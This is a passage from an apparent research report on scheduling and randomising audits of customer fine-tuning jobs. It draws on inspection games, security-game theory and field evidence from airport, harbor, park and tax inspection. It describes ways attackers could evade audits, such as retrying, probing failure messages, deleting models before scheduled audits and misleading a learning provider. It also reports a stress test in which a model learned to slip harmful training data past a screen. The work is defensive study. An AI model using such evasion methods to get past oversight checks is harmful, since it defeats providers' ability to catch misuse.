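| Visible, on the best fixed date | 6.0 months | 7.7 months |
| Hidden, on a random date | 4.4 months | 6.8 months |

These delays also determine the penalty needed for deterrence, because in this model the violator keeps any gains made before detection. At 56.2% detection, the penalty must exceed 64% of a year's gain if the inspection is visible and 57% if it is hidden. A larger penalty gives the inspector more choice of timing. If the penalty were 80% of a year's gain, a visible inspection at any time between about 2.4 and 7.7 months would deter violations.

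Nuclear inspectors use this work to plan real visits. They verify a plant's whole inventory at the end of the year and make interim visits to find any diversion sooner. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) report in *Unannounced Interim Inspections* that the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, were strongly interested in making these interim visits unannounced at European plants. A research project applied the models to two kinds of plant in one country. The operator knows how many visits there will be but not when. With two visits and a 56.2% detection probability, the model schedules the visits about 3.2 and 6.4 months into the year. The average delay in detecting a diversion is then 5.6 months, if there are no false alarms.

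These dates are fixed, so an operator who solved the same equations could predict them. This doesn't matter in the model, because the operator can start a violation only at the beginning of the year or right after a visit. An operator who could start at any time and hide the evidence before each visit would benefit from knowing the dates. The model also assumes that a missed violation is detected at the end of the year, but fine-tuning has no such final check. The closest equivalent is the day the provider retires the base model, which ends the harm even if nobody detected the violation.

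### Random dates or a fixed calendar

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study when inspections should follow a fixed schedule. In their model, a firm's quality changes over time, partly by chance and partly through its own effort. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and a regulator publishes the result of each inspection.

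In this model, inspections motivate the firm to make an effort and give the regulator useful information. If only effort matters, the best plan is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If information matters most, regular reviews are better, because an inspection soon after the last one is unlikely to find anything new. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of the first case, since a restaurant could clean up just before an announced visit. Aircraft, which get one kind of check every 400 to 600 flight hours, are closer to the second case.

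Random inspection takes fewer visits to keep a firm making an effort, because under a fixed schedule the firm's incentive is weakest right after each visit, when the next one is furthest away. Suppose an inspection a year away motivates a firm 37% as much as an immediate one, and the firm needs at least 50% to keep making an effort (invented figures). A fixed schedule then requires a visit every 8.3 months, or 1.44 a year, while random visits need to average only one a year.

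When both purposes matter, the best plan can combine scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, a firm gets a holiday, a fixed period without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and moves the rest into a pool for random inspection. With the same figures and a three-month holiday, the regulator would inspect 28% of firms as their holidays ended and the rest at random, at an average rate of one inspection per firm a year. Overall, this plan takes about 1.04 inspections per firm a year, slightly more than the purely random plan.

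The firm in this model wants a good reputation, which many attackers don't care about. But attackers can also prepare for a visit, for example by deleting a harmful model before a scheduled audit. The next table compares three ways to schedule four audits a year, where each audit has an independent 56.2% chance of detecting a harmful model. It assumes the attacker times the release as well as the schedule allows.

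| Schedule | Average time to detection if the model stays in use | Chance of detection if the attacker deletes it after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months, on published dates | 5.3 months | 0% |
| Every three months, from a secret starting date | 3.8 months | 37% |
| At random, at a constant rate | 5.3 months | 31% |

The secret calendar works best until the attacker learns one audit date, which reveals all the others. Random audits don't have this weakness. A provider could also keep deleted models for a few months so it can still audit them, but this might break its promises about customers' data.

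### Before release, during training and in use

The first audit of a fine-tuned model should come before release, because the model can't do harm until it is released and the provider controls the release date. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, need to spread their visits because a plant operator can begin stealing on any day of the year. If the harm would build up evenly over a year, an audit at release with a 56.2% chance of detection would still allow 44% of that harm on average. One hidden audit on a random later date, chosen as in Rothenstein and Zamir's model, would allow 57%.

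A second audit that uses the same tools on the same model is no more likely to succeed on day 90 than on day 1, and by day 90 the attacker has had the model for three months. A provider that wants two such audits should run both before release. It should save later audits for when it has something new to work with, such as records of how the customer has used the model, a better auditing agent, or knowledge of a newly discovered kind of attack.

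Later audits are still useful because they can catch harmful jobs that the provider didn't select for audit before release, and because an attacker who passes the first audit can still be caught. OpenAI will soon be able to run only later audits, since its tuned models will outlast its fine-tuning service. A good time to audit those models again would be after an upgrade to the auditing agent, in random order if there are too many to audit at once.

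After a clean audit, a provider can safely pause inspections of the audited model, but not of the customer's new jobs. The weights of a finished model don't change, so repeating the same audit a week later would add little. But a customer who knows that a clean audit brings three months without inspection can submit a harmful job the next day. If a customer trains an audited model further, the provider should treat the result as a new model.

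Providers can also audit checkpoints, the intermediate versions of the model saved during training. These audits don't make the customer wait longer, and if a checkpoint fails, the provider can stop the job and save the remaining compute. However, auditing a checkpoint from halfway through training can't detect what the model learns afterward, so the finished model still needs an audit. If the service lets customers use checkpoints, each one is a release and needs its own audit.

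### When customers can download the weights

*Timely inspection and deterrence* models agreements with a critical time, the longest that a violation can go undetected without defeating the purpose of the agreement. For a harmful model on a provider's servers, the critical time depends on how long the attacker needs the model. Someone running a fraud may need months, while someone who wants one set of instructions may need ten minutes. If the customer can download the weights, the critical time is zero, because the provider can't take them back or switch the model off.

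An audit after a download can still lead to a ban or a lost deposit, but the attacker keeps the model, so deterrence requires a much larger penalty. If the provider audits every job with a 56.2% chance of detecting an attack, the penalty needed to deter one rises from 0.78 to 1.78 times the attacker's gain when the audit comes after the download instead of before. A service that allows downloads should therefore do all its audits before the download and make customers wait for the result.

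Microsoft avoids this problem in its pay-per-use service by not allowing downloads. Providers of closed models have a commercial reason to do the same, because a tuned copy contains nearly everything in the original. Downloads are therefore probably most common for models whose weights are already public, where even a perfectly timed audit prevents little harm. Audits before release would matter most if a provider let customers download a tuned version of a closed model.

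## Attackers who test the checks and learn from the results

Most of the calculations so far give an attacker one attempt. But a customer whose job fails an audit can change it and resubmit it, or come back with a new account. Each result also gives the attacker some evidence about the checks and the provider some evidence about attackers.

### What an attacker can know

An attacker may know which checks a provider has, how often it uses each one, and what happened to earlier jobs.

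It does little harm if attackers learn the inspection rates, because the provider chose them assuming attackers would find out. It is more dangerous if they learn which checks exist, because they can then look for a job that passes every check, and choosing checks at random won't stop it. Learning the results of earlier jobs weakens random inspection but doesn't defeat it. Attackers can resubmit a job that failed, and it may not be audited the next time, but each submission still faces the same chance of an audit.

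The draw also has to stay secret. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) considers attackers who find out, from an insider or by watching, whether the defender is protecting certain targets at that moment. In the earlier example with software, finance and chemistry jobs, an attacker who knew only the audit rates gained 5.3. If the attacker could also learn whether the provider would audit the next software job, they would submit a finance job when it would and a software job when it wouldn't, and would gain 6.9 on average. Making the draw only after the customer submits the job, as recommended earlier, prevents this.

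### Repeated attempts

Suppose a provider audits every job and catches 56.2% of harmful ones, the rate that Egler and colleagues measured. If attempts are independent and failure has no consequences, an attacker gets at least one of *k* jobs through with probability 1 − 0.562^*k*. The probability is 44% for one attempt, 82% for three and 94% for five. The audit would have to catch 83% of harmful jobs to keep an attacker's chance of success over three attempts at 44%.

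Penalties change this less than one might expect. Let *s* be the chance that the provider catches an attempt, *G* the attacker's gain and *F* the loss from each failure. An attacker who keeps trying until a job gets through fails *s*/(1 − *s*) times on average, so the whole campaign is worth

*G* − *F*·*s*/(1 − *s*).

This is positive exactly when a single attempt is worthwhile. Retries therefore don't raise the audit rate needed to deter an attacker, as long as the attacker loses *F* again with every failure. But an attacker who keeps trying despite the penalty will eventually succeed.

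Many penalties are weaker when repeated. An attacker may lose a valuable old account in the first ban but only a nearly worthless new one in each later ban. The next table compares several rules for an attacker who values the harmful model at $1,000. It assumes that the provider audits every job and keeps a $120 fee when a job fails, except in the first row. The other figures are invented.

| After a failed job | Attempts available | Chance that one succeeds | Average loss from failures |
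|---|---|---|---|
| No consequence | Unlimited | Almost 100% | $0 |
| The attacker loses the fee | Unlimited | Almost 100% | $154 |
| Ban, and a new account costs $50 | Unlimited | Almost 100% | $218 |
| Ban, and the attacker has three usable identities | 3 | 82% | $127 |
| 60-day wait, and the attacker needs the model within 100 days | 2 | 68% | $105 |
| Ban, and the attacker has one usable identity | 1 | 44% | $67 |

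Small costs hardly matter to this attacker, who would give up only if each failure cost about $780. Limits on the number of attempts matter much more, and verified identity makes those limits enforceable. A waiting period works only if the attacker can't use other accounts to submit jobs in the meantime.

Limits also affect honest customers. With a false positive rate of 1%, a customer who submits 12 honest jobs a year has an 11% chance of at least one false flag. A rule that bans customers after three flags would wrongly ban about one such customer in 5,000 each year. At a 5% false positive rate, it would ban about one in 50. The risk could be higher for some customers, such as a company that moderates abusive comments and may get a false flag on every job. A provider should therefore count only the failures that a human reviewer has confirmed, though each failure it doesn't count gives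 an attacker another attempt.

### Submitting the same job again

The 82% figure assumes that a second audit of the same job is as likely to miss as the first. Some jobs are harder to detect than others, so results on the same job will tend to agree. Suppose the audit catches half of harmful jobs 90% of the time and the other half 22.4% of the time, which still averages 56.2%. An attacker who submits the same job three times then succeeds 63% of the time. If the audit always gave the same result for the same job, resubmitting would not help and the attacker would succeed 44% of the time.

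A provider can get close to that last figure by keeping a record of failed datasets and rejecting near copies without a new audit. This matters even more if the provider chooses its checks at random. In the earlier two-check example, the best mix detected 45% of harmful jobs. If the provider drew a new check for each resubmission, an attacker with three attempts would get through about 91% of the time. If the provider instead rejected every resubmission of a failed dataset, the attacker would get through 55% of the time.

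An attacker who changes the job between attempts can avoid this rule and may also make the job harder to detect each time. If each failure let the attacker reduce the detection rate by ten percentage points (another invented figure), the chance of succeeding within three attempts would again be about 91%. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an October 2026 stress test by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, found that a model allowed to practice against a data screen eventually got harmful training data past it.

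A detection rate measured on first attempts therefore overstates how often the checks will catch an adaptive attacker. A provider should measure how its checks perform against testers who see the results and try again, then use those measurements to set the limit on attempts. It should count attempts across all accounts that share an identity or a payment method. The limit is useless for any check that attackers can run themselves, such as a public moderation filter, because they can practice on their own copy and submit only the final version, so the costly audit should not rely mainly on tools that anyone can use.

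### What a failure message gives away

A provider can't completely hide an audit's result, because customers know a job failed when the provider refuses to deploy their model. A plain pass or fail gives the customer at most one bit of information. OpenAI names which of 13 categories failed, so a message could in principle take 8,192 forms and carry up to 13 bits. Real messages carry much less, because most jobs pass and most failures probably involve only a few categories.

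Suppose a job fails in one of 13 categories and the customer wants to know which. If the audit reports only pass or fail, the customer could find the category in at most four more jobs by leaving out the data for about half of the suspected categories each time. The next table assumes that each job takes a day and that the audit always gives the same result for the same data.

| Message | Jobs needed | Time needed |
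|---|---|---|
| Category named at once | 1 | 1 day |
| Pass or fail at once | 5 | 5 days |
| Category named after a week | 1 | 8 days |
| Pass or fail after a week | 5 | 40 days |

The delay holds up everyone, including honest customers with a product to launch. Coarse messages lead attackers to run extra jobs, each of which uses up one of their attempts. Honest customers also face extra fees and false flags because of these messages, but they can ask a person for help.

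Naming the category of harm helps honest customers more than attackers. A company that learns its dataset contains threats can delete them. An attacker usually knows already what is harmful in the data, and wants to know how the check detected it. A list of the flagged examples, or a description of the test the model failed, would reveal much more about that. A numerical risk score would help the attacker even more, since it would show whether each change had brought the job closer to passing.

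It therefore makes sense to give more detail after some checks than others. A cheap filter mainly stops mistakes and careless attackers, so its messages can be detailed and immediate. After a costly audit, the provider could name only the category of problem or simply refuse the job, and let a reviewer explain more to customers whose identity is verified. If the provider also varies its thresholds at random, as Lisý proposes, an attacker learns less from each result about where the threshold is.

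### Attackers who see only a few audits

Security games usually assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities exactly. An attacker who has to estimate them from experience will often be wrong. If a provider audits 40% of jobs but doesn't announce the rate, a customer who can tell which of their 20 jobs were audited could easily estimate it at anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Such errors can lead someone to attack even when the audit rate is high enough to deter an attacker who knows it. In the basic inspection game, a rate of about 36% was enough to deter attackers whose penalty was four times their gain. With a true rate of 40%, an attacker has a 42% chance of seeing seven or fewer audits in 20 jobs. An attacker who relied only on that experience would estimate the rate at 35% or less and conclude that an attack was worthwhile. A provider that wants to deter attackers should therefore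 announce the rate.

An, Kempe and colleagues (*Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, 2012) model an attacker who starts with a belief about the defender's strategy, observes it a fixed number of times, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The defender knows the attacker's initial belief and the number of observations, and plans for the mistakes the attacker is likely to make. More observations don't always help the attacker. In one example with two targets worth 1 and 0.99, the defender's expected loss falls from 0.497 to 0.469 when the attacker makes two observations instead of one. After two observations, the attacker often believes that both targets have equal protection and chooses the more valuable one, so the defender can protect it more heavily.

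In random games with payoffs between −100 and 100, defenders did much better when they planned for an attacker with limited observations. Against an attacker who made five observations, a defender who planned for a fully informed attacker did 35.9 points worse than one who knew the true number. A defender who guessed six observations did only 1.9 points worse, and one who guessed four did 4.7 points worse. But a large underestimate could be worse than the standard assumption that the attacker is fully informed. Against an attacker who made ten observations, a defender who planned for one lost 41.0 points relative to one who knew the true number, while a defender who planned for a fully informed attacker lost 26.2.

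These gains depend on an attacker who learns slowly. In the standard setting for these tests, the attacker's initial belief counted as much as 55 observations, so ten real observations barely changed it. The defender also had to know that belief. A provider has no comparable knowledge of its attackers, and some attackers may share what they learn.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, show when a defender can ignore the problem. They assume a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and an attacker who believes that the observed frequencies are the true ones. If the defender has *m* resources that can each protect up to *h* targets, and the attacker makes *k* observations, planning for a fully informed attacker costs the defender at most

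O(√(ln(*mhk*)/*k*)).

The O means that the loss is at most a constant times this expression. For one resource that protects one target, with payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof limits the loss to about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000. The limit is therefore reassuring only when the attacker has made many observations.

It also fails outside zero-sum games. In one of the paper's examples, two targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender much prefers an attack on the first. The standard plan protects both equally and assumes the attacker will choose the first. An attacker with imperfect observations is just as likely to choose the second, which lowers the defender's average payoff by about half a point, however many observations the attacker makes. Protecting the second target slightly more would avoid nearly all of this loss, so the margin suggested earlier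 between software and finance jobs also helps against attackers who misjudge the audit rates.

### Learning what attackers want

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia point out in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that the defender's best strategy can only be as good as the model of the game it is based on. No provider knows how much attackers value each kind of harmful job, but it could try different audit rates and watch how attackers respond.

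*Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, a 2014 paper by the same three researchers, gives a method for doing this without any prior knowledge of the attacker's payoffs. The defender commits to some coverage, sees which target the attacker picks, and repeats. For *n* targets, the method comes within *ε* of the best payoff, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, after

O(*n*^6.5 (log(*n*/(*εδ*)) + *L*))

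attacks, where *L* measures how many digits it takes to write down the payoffs. The method assumes a single type of attacker who always makes the best immediate choice. It also assumes that if any coverage makes a target the attacker's favorite, a reasonably large range of coverage does. Otherwise the defender might never find the coverage it needs.

The power of 6.5 makes the guarantee weak for a provider with many kinds of job, since *n*^6.5 is about 33 trillion for 120 kinds. Later work reduced the main factor to *n*³, or about 1.7 million, and then to roughly *n*. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that learning in this way may be questionable against terrorists, though they consider it reasonable against smugglers. The same distinction applies to fine-tuning, where a provider could learn from repeated attempts at fraud but can't safely learn from repeated attempts to build a weapon.

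Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, allow the attackers to differ. In each round, an attacker of one of *k* known types arrives, in an order that an adversary has chosen. They measure regret, which is how much worse the defender does in total than it would have done with the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight. Over *T* rounds, the regret is at most

O(√(*Tn*²*k* log *nk*))

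if the defender learns the type of each attacker, and

O(*T*^(2/3) *nk* log^(1/3) *nk*)

if it sees only which target each one attacked. In both cases the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The second bound requires that the adversary fix the order of attackers in advance, while the first holds even if the adversary reacts to the defender's past choices.

With three kinds of job and five types of attacker, and ignoring the unstated constants, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 12,000 attacks if the provider can identify each attacker's type. If it can't, this takes about 9 million attacks. A provider that faces 100 attacks a month would need ten years even in the easier case. These are worst-case limits, so real learning could be much faster, but a provider shouldn't count on it. If attackers can be of any type, no method can guarantee that the average regret will fall.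 Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which any learning method loses at least half a point per round compared with the best fixed strategy.

A provider also sees a distorted sample of attacks, because it finds most harmful jobs by auditing. If it audits 65% of software jobs and 15% of finance jobs, and equal numbers of each are harmful, it will catch more than four times as many harmful software jobs as harmful finance jobs. Unless it corrects for the audit rates, it will conclude that attackers prefer software and move even more audits there. Balcan and colleagues' second method partly avoids this problem, because it requires observing only one chosen target at a time.

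### Attackers who mislead a learning provider

An attacker who knows that the provider is learning has a reason to act against their own short-term interest. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two sites, A and B. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and the defender loses 1 at either site. A defender who knows these values guards A three quarters of the time, and the attacker gains 0.75 on average. If the attacker behaves as though both sites were worth 1, the defender learns to guard them equally. The attacker then attacks A and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender's average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

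Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to play the maximin strategy, which limits the defender's loss against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have computed that strategy without learning anything about the attacker.

In the fine-tuning example, the provider loses most from harmful software models, so its maximin strategy puts all of its audits on software. Attackers could lead the provider to adopt this strategy by acting as if software were worth far more to them than it is, submitting software jobs until the provider audited 80% of them. They could then switch to finance, which the provider would no longer audit, and gain 6.0 instead of 5.3.

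The proof leaves out the cost of the deception. It assumes that the learning period is short compared with what follows, and that the attacker keeps up the pretense afterward. In fine-tuning, each misleading job can cost the attacker a fee and an account. Lower audit rates also benefit every other attacker, so a single small attacker has little reason to pay for the deception. An organized group with many cheap accounts is more likely to try it.

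A defender can respond by committing in advance to a policy for how it will react to whatever it learns. In the example with the guard, the defender could decide to guard B slightly less than the learned strategy recommends. An attacker who pretends that the sites are equally valuable then has to attack B to keep up the pretense, and gains only about 0.5, which is less than it would gain by being honest. For security games with a known, finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues found a fast way to compute the best policy. In their random games, the defender usually lost little by ignoring deception. It lost much more when the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other type then had someone useful to imitate.

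In Stackelberg games in general, the leader's best policy is much harder to find. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that no fast method can find even a good approximation unless P = NP. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the follower's problem is easier, because in the settings studied the follower can always compute a nearly optimal set of false payoffs.

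Another defense is to learn slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study an attacker who cares about the future but values each round at only *γ* times the one before, where *γ* is less than 1. If the defender waits *D* rounds before reacting to anything the attacker does, the most that the attacker can gain from misleading it is *γ*^*D*/(1 − *γ*). With a long enough wait, this is less than some small amount *ε*, so the attacker never gives up more than *ε* in any round to deceive the defender. The required wait is

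*D* = *T*_γ ln(*T*_γ/*ε*), rounded up, where *T*_γ = 1/(1 − *γ*).

For payoffs between 0 and 1 and an *ε* of 0.1, the wait is 47 rounds if the attacker discounts each round by 10%, and 691 if the attacker discounts by only 1%. The defender's learning method must also tolerate small errors in the attacker's choices. Haghtalab and colleagues designed such a method, with a total regret of Õ(*n*(log *T* + *T*_γ)) over *T* rounds, where Õ leaves out further logarithmic factors. It assumes one long-lived attacker with fixed payoffs, and a defender who knows how patient the attacker is. A variant works without that knowledge, but its regret is somewhat larger, at Õ(*n* log *T* (log *T* + *T*_γ)).

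A provider should delay only changes to its audit rates and still block a harmful job at once. Reviewing the rates every few months, using results from many customers, would make it hard for any one attacker to influence them. The provider would also respond slowly to real changes in what attackers want, so it might make an exception when it discovers a new and serious kind of attack.

### Secrecy against randomness

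A provider could rely on a secret rule for choosing which jobs to audit. Suppose it can audit half of its jobs, and half of all jobs have more than 1,000 examples. Attackers who know nothing about the audits submit 70% of their harmful jobs above that size, but could just as well use smaller ones. The table compares three policies at a 56.2% detection rate. The other figures are invented.

| Policy | Caught while the rule is secret | Caught once attackers know it |
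|---|---|---|
| Audit every large job and no small ones | 39% | 0% |
| Audit half of all jobs at random | 28% | 28% |
| Audit 60% of large jobs and 40% of small ones at random | 30% | 22% |

The fixed rule catches more harmful jobs overall only if it stays secret for more than 71% of the attacks. That seems unlikely if customers can tell which jobs the provider audits. A customer could submit five harmless small jobs and see no audits, which would happen only 3% of the time if the provider were auditing half of all jobs at random. Kim and colleagues warn that even a limited leak can let attackers exploit a predictable pattern. They recommend planning as if attackers can see the audit policy, because a policy that works under partial leaks will probably also work when less leaks out.

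The even random policy catches 28% whatever attackers know, so keeping it secret doesn't help. When inspection rates are unequal, the policy guarantees a minimum level of protection, and attackers who know less can do worse. For example, the best split of inspections between software, finance and chemistry jobs limits a fully informed attacker to a gain of 5.3, but an attacker who picked among the three at random would gain only 4.5. Blum and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, the best plan against a fully informed attacker never does worse against one who has seen less.

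Korzhyk and colleagues model the cases between these extremes, where the attacker observes the defender's strategy only with some probability. If a provider could estimate that probability, it could decide how far to favor large jobs in the example. The policy in the last row catches slightly more harmful jobs than auditing evenly does while the rule is secret, and it still catches 22% of them once attackers know the rule.

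## Results of randomized inspection in airports, patrols and tax offices

In theory, random audits hold up well against attackers who study them. Airport police, the US Coast Guard, park rangers and tax authorities have tried randomized or model-planned inspection in practice. Such a policy can make inspectors harder to predict, help them find more violations, or deter violations. Any of these effects can occur without the others, and most of the published evidence on security games concerns predictability.

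### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007. It set the times and locations of vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and the times of dog patrols in its eight terminals. ARMOR solved a security game with several types of attacker and drew each schedule at random from the solution.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes how the police checkpoints changed after ARMOR was introduced. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and moved it between locations in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who watched long enough could predict the next location. With ARMOR, the police ran several checkpoints and moved them during the day. The schedule clearly became harder to predict, but not all of the credit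 belongs to the software. A larger security budget paid for the extra checkpoints, and rolling dice each morning would also have broken the sequence.

The evidence for ARMOR's schedules over uniform random ones comes from its game model and from laboratory experiments. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams assigned uniformly at random. That result assumes that attackers choose perfectly and uses payoffs that experts estimated. Multiplying the defender's losses from successful attacks by four barely changed the schedules, and letting attackers break ties against the police made little difference to the result. In the laboratory games, players earned money by trying to steal treasure from pirates who guarded it on different schedules. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every condition, whether or not the players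 could observe the defense.

The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, including 22 guns in one stop. Taylor and colleagues call these finds encouraging but "not conclusive", and they give no figures for an earlier month. According to *AI for Social Impact*, gun and drug seizures rose significantly after the police adopted ARMOR. But a police force with more checkpoints will find more guns wherever the checkpoints are. Seizures are also an awkward measure of deterrence, because they would fall if people stopped bringing guns to the airport.

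Nobody knows whether ARMOR prevented an attack. Measuring deterrence would require counting the attacks that didn't happen, and Taylor and colleagues say that switching the system on and off to compare days would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. *Security Applications* (2009) also notes that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible for deployed systems. A fine-tuning provider could measure deterrence more easily, because harmful jobs are probably much more common than attacks on airports and the provider can apply different audit rates to different customers at the same time.

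The police could override ARMOR's schedules but in practice did not. They used the program for about ten years, until conditions at the airport changed, according to CREATE, a research center at the University of Southern California that supported the work. This shows that a police force can follow a random schedule for years, which matters to a provider worried that its staff won't.

### Air marshals, harbor patrols and fare inspectors

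The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a related program, IRIS, since 2009 to decide which flights get marshals, as CREATE's *Developing Algorithms and Software Assistants for Security Domains* describes. Attacks on aircraft are too rare to show whether IRIS reduced them. The main published evidence of its value is an economic model, discussed below.

PROTECT does the same for Coast Guard boats that patrol harbors. It sends more patrols to valuable targets and randomizes the rest of the schedule. After the Coast Guard adopted PROTECT in Boston, the patterns visible in earlier patrol schedules disappeared, and boats visited high-value sites more often. As at the airport, these results don't measure how attackers responded.

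One estimate, from *Customer Satisfaction Feedback on R&D Projects* (Byrd, Maya and colleagues, 2025), is that PROTECT improved operations by 50%. The paper was testing a questionnaire, and only two people answered it for PROTECT. One was a research staff member and the other had directed the center that funded the project. They agreed with each other, but the figure is their opinion, and nobody measured how well patrols worked before and after PROTECT was introduced.

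Fare inspection is a better subject for an experiment, because people skip fares every day and inspectors can count them. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports controlled experiments with TRUSTS, a scheduling system for the Los Angeles Metro, and describes them as the largest field evaluation of security games by duration and number of officers. The size of the experiments doesn't show that fewer people skipped fares. Inspectors catch more people when a schedule sends them where evasion is common, even if total evasion stays the same. To find out whether evasion fell, the Metro would also have to check a random sample of passengers before and after introducing TRUSTS.

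Similarly, when a provider targets its audits at risky jobs, its catch rate measures how well it chooses which jobs to audit. The provider can tell whether attackers are submitting fewer harmful jobs only by auditing a random sample of all jobs.

### What the $100 million counts

Supporters of security games often cite savings of more than $100 million. Kim and colleagues, who propose using these games in AI oversight, write that deployments at the airport, the Coast Guard and the air marshals have saved the US government that much. The Mittal Institute (2022), a South Asia research center at Harvard, likewise credits the research with saving US agencies the same amount.

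Kim and colleagues cite two benefit-cost studies, both with authors from CREATE. One, *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), gives a median net benefit of about $385 million for ten research products combined, with a range from $54 million to $877 million. ARMOR and PROTECT account for about $64 million of the $385 million. The other products include swabs for detecting explosives and a model that predicts coastal floods.

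The total for security games passes $100 million only with IRIS, which the other study covers. von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, list all three programs:

| Program | Cost | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS (air marshals) | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT (harbor patrols) | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR (airport police) | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |

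*Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) estimates ARMOR's benefit at $3.18 million a year. About $3.03 million of this is the pay saved by running two teams instead of four, and the other $145,000 is the value of extra drug and gun seizures. The total does not include any value for prevented attacks.

The police may not have cut their teams in half. Taylor and colleagues describe a larger budget and more checkpoints in the early years, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% cut in staff. The halving may reflect the model's result for dog teams, where three did better than six. If so, the saving is what the police would have had to spend to get the same protection without ARMOR, and the government got no money back.

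The estimate for PROTECT differs in kind because von Winterfeldt and colleagues class its benefit as reduced vulnerability to attack rather than as a cost saving. For the airport patrols and the air marshals, Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, model what security costs and how much it reduces risk, assuming that agencies spend rationally. Roughly, if the last dollar an agency spends on security buys a dollar's worth of safety, analysts can infer from its budget what a given percentage improvement is worth, even without knowing the actual risk of an attack. Farrow and von Winterfeldt find large net benefits for both programs but are very uncertain how much either one reduced risk.

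Most of the claimed saving is the modeled value of safer flights. The estimates also come from the center that supported the research, although von Winterfeldt and colleagues say peer reviewers received them favorably. They are reasonable evidence that the software cost little compared with what it scheduled, but they are not a sound basis for a provider to predict how many harmful jobs random audits would prevent.

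### Snares and predicted risk

PAWS, a program for park rangers, has had more rigorous field tests. It uses data from past patrols to predict where poachers are likely to set snares, then plans routes. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, tested the predictions at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They picked areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, sorted them by predicted risk, and sent rangers there without telling them the predictions.

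The table combines the results of both Ugandan trials, which ran from November 2017 to March 2018. It also gives the results of the first Cambodian trial, which ran from December 2018 to January 2019. Each grid cell covers one square kilometer.

| Predicted risk | Uganda: cells with poaching | Uganda: km patrolled per cell | Cambodia: cells with poaching | Cambodia: km patrolled per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
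| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 5.0 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 2.5 |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 2.1 | 5 of 40 (13%) | 2.8 |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | 2.5 | 0 of 36 (0%) | 2.3 |

A second Cambodian trial gave similar results, with poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk cells. Differences this large would be unlikely if the predictions were worthless (p = 0.01 for Uganda, and 0.02 and 0.007 for the Cambodian trials). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the cells came in blocks of neighbors and one busy group of poachers could affect a whole block. In Cambodia, Xu and colleagues selected only five blocks for each level of risk.

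Another weakness of the Ugandan result is that rangers patrolled the high-risk cells about twice as thoroughly as the others, apparently because they already suspected poaching there. Per 100 km of patrol, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells, so the high-risk group no longer ranks above the medium-risk one. Xu and colleagues prefer to count by cell, because the model predicts whether a cell contains poaching at all, and a second pass through the same cell can't add to the count. The first Cambodian trial is more convincing because patrol effort was nearly equal and the high-risk cells still yielded three times as many finds per kilometer as the medium-risk ones. At Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, an earlier test described in *AI for Social Impact* found about ten times as many snares per kilometer in high-threat areas.

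During the first month in Cambodia, the rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. This is weak evidence for PAWS because the rangers were searching places they had rarely visited. Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing a test with past averages, since staffing and illegal markets change. They report that accounting for uncertainty in the model's predictions increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%, but they got that figure by scoring patrol plans with the model, not from field results.

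These trials tested whether a risk score points inspectors to the right places. None of them measured whether poaching fell or compared random patrols with predictable ones. A provider could copy the design by having auditors examine equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-risk jobs, with the same tools and time for each, without seeing the scores until they finish. Any violations they found among the low-risk jobs would be ones the score had missed.

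### Danish taxpayers who knew their chance of an audit

Better evidence on deterrence comes from taxes. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority chose half of them at random for thorough audits and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said that an audit was certain and others gave a 50% chance, while a comparison group received no letter.

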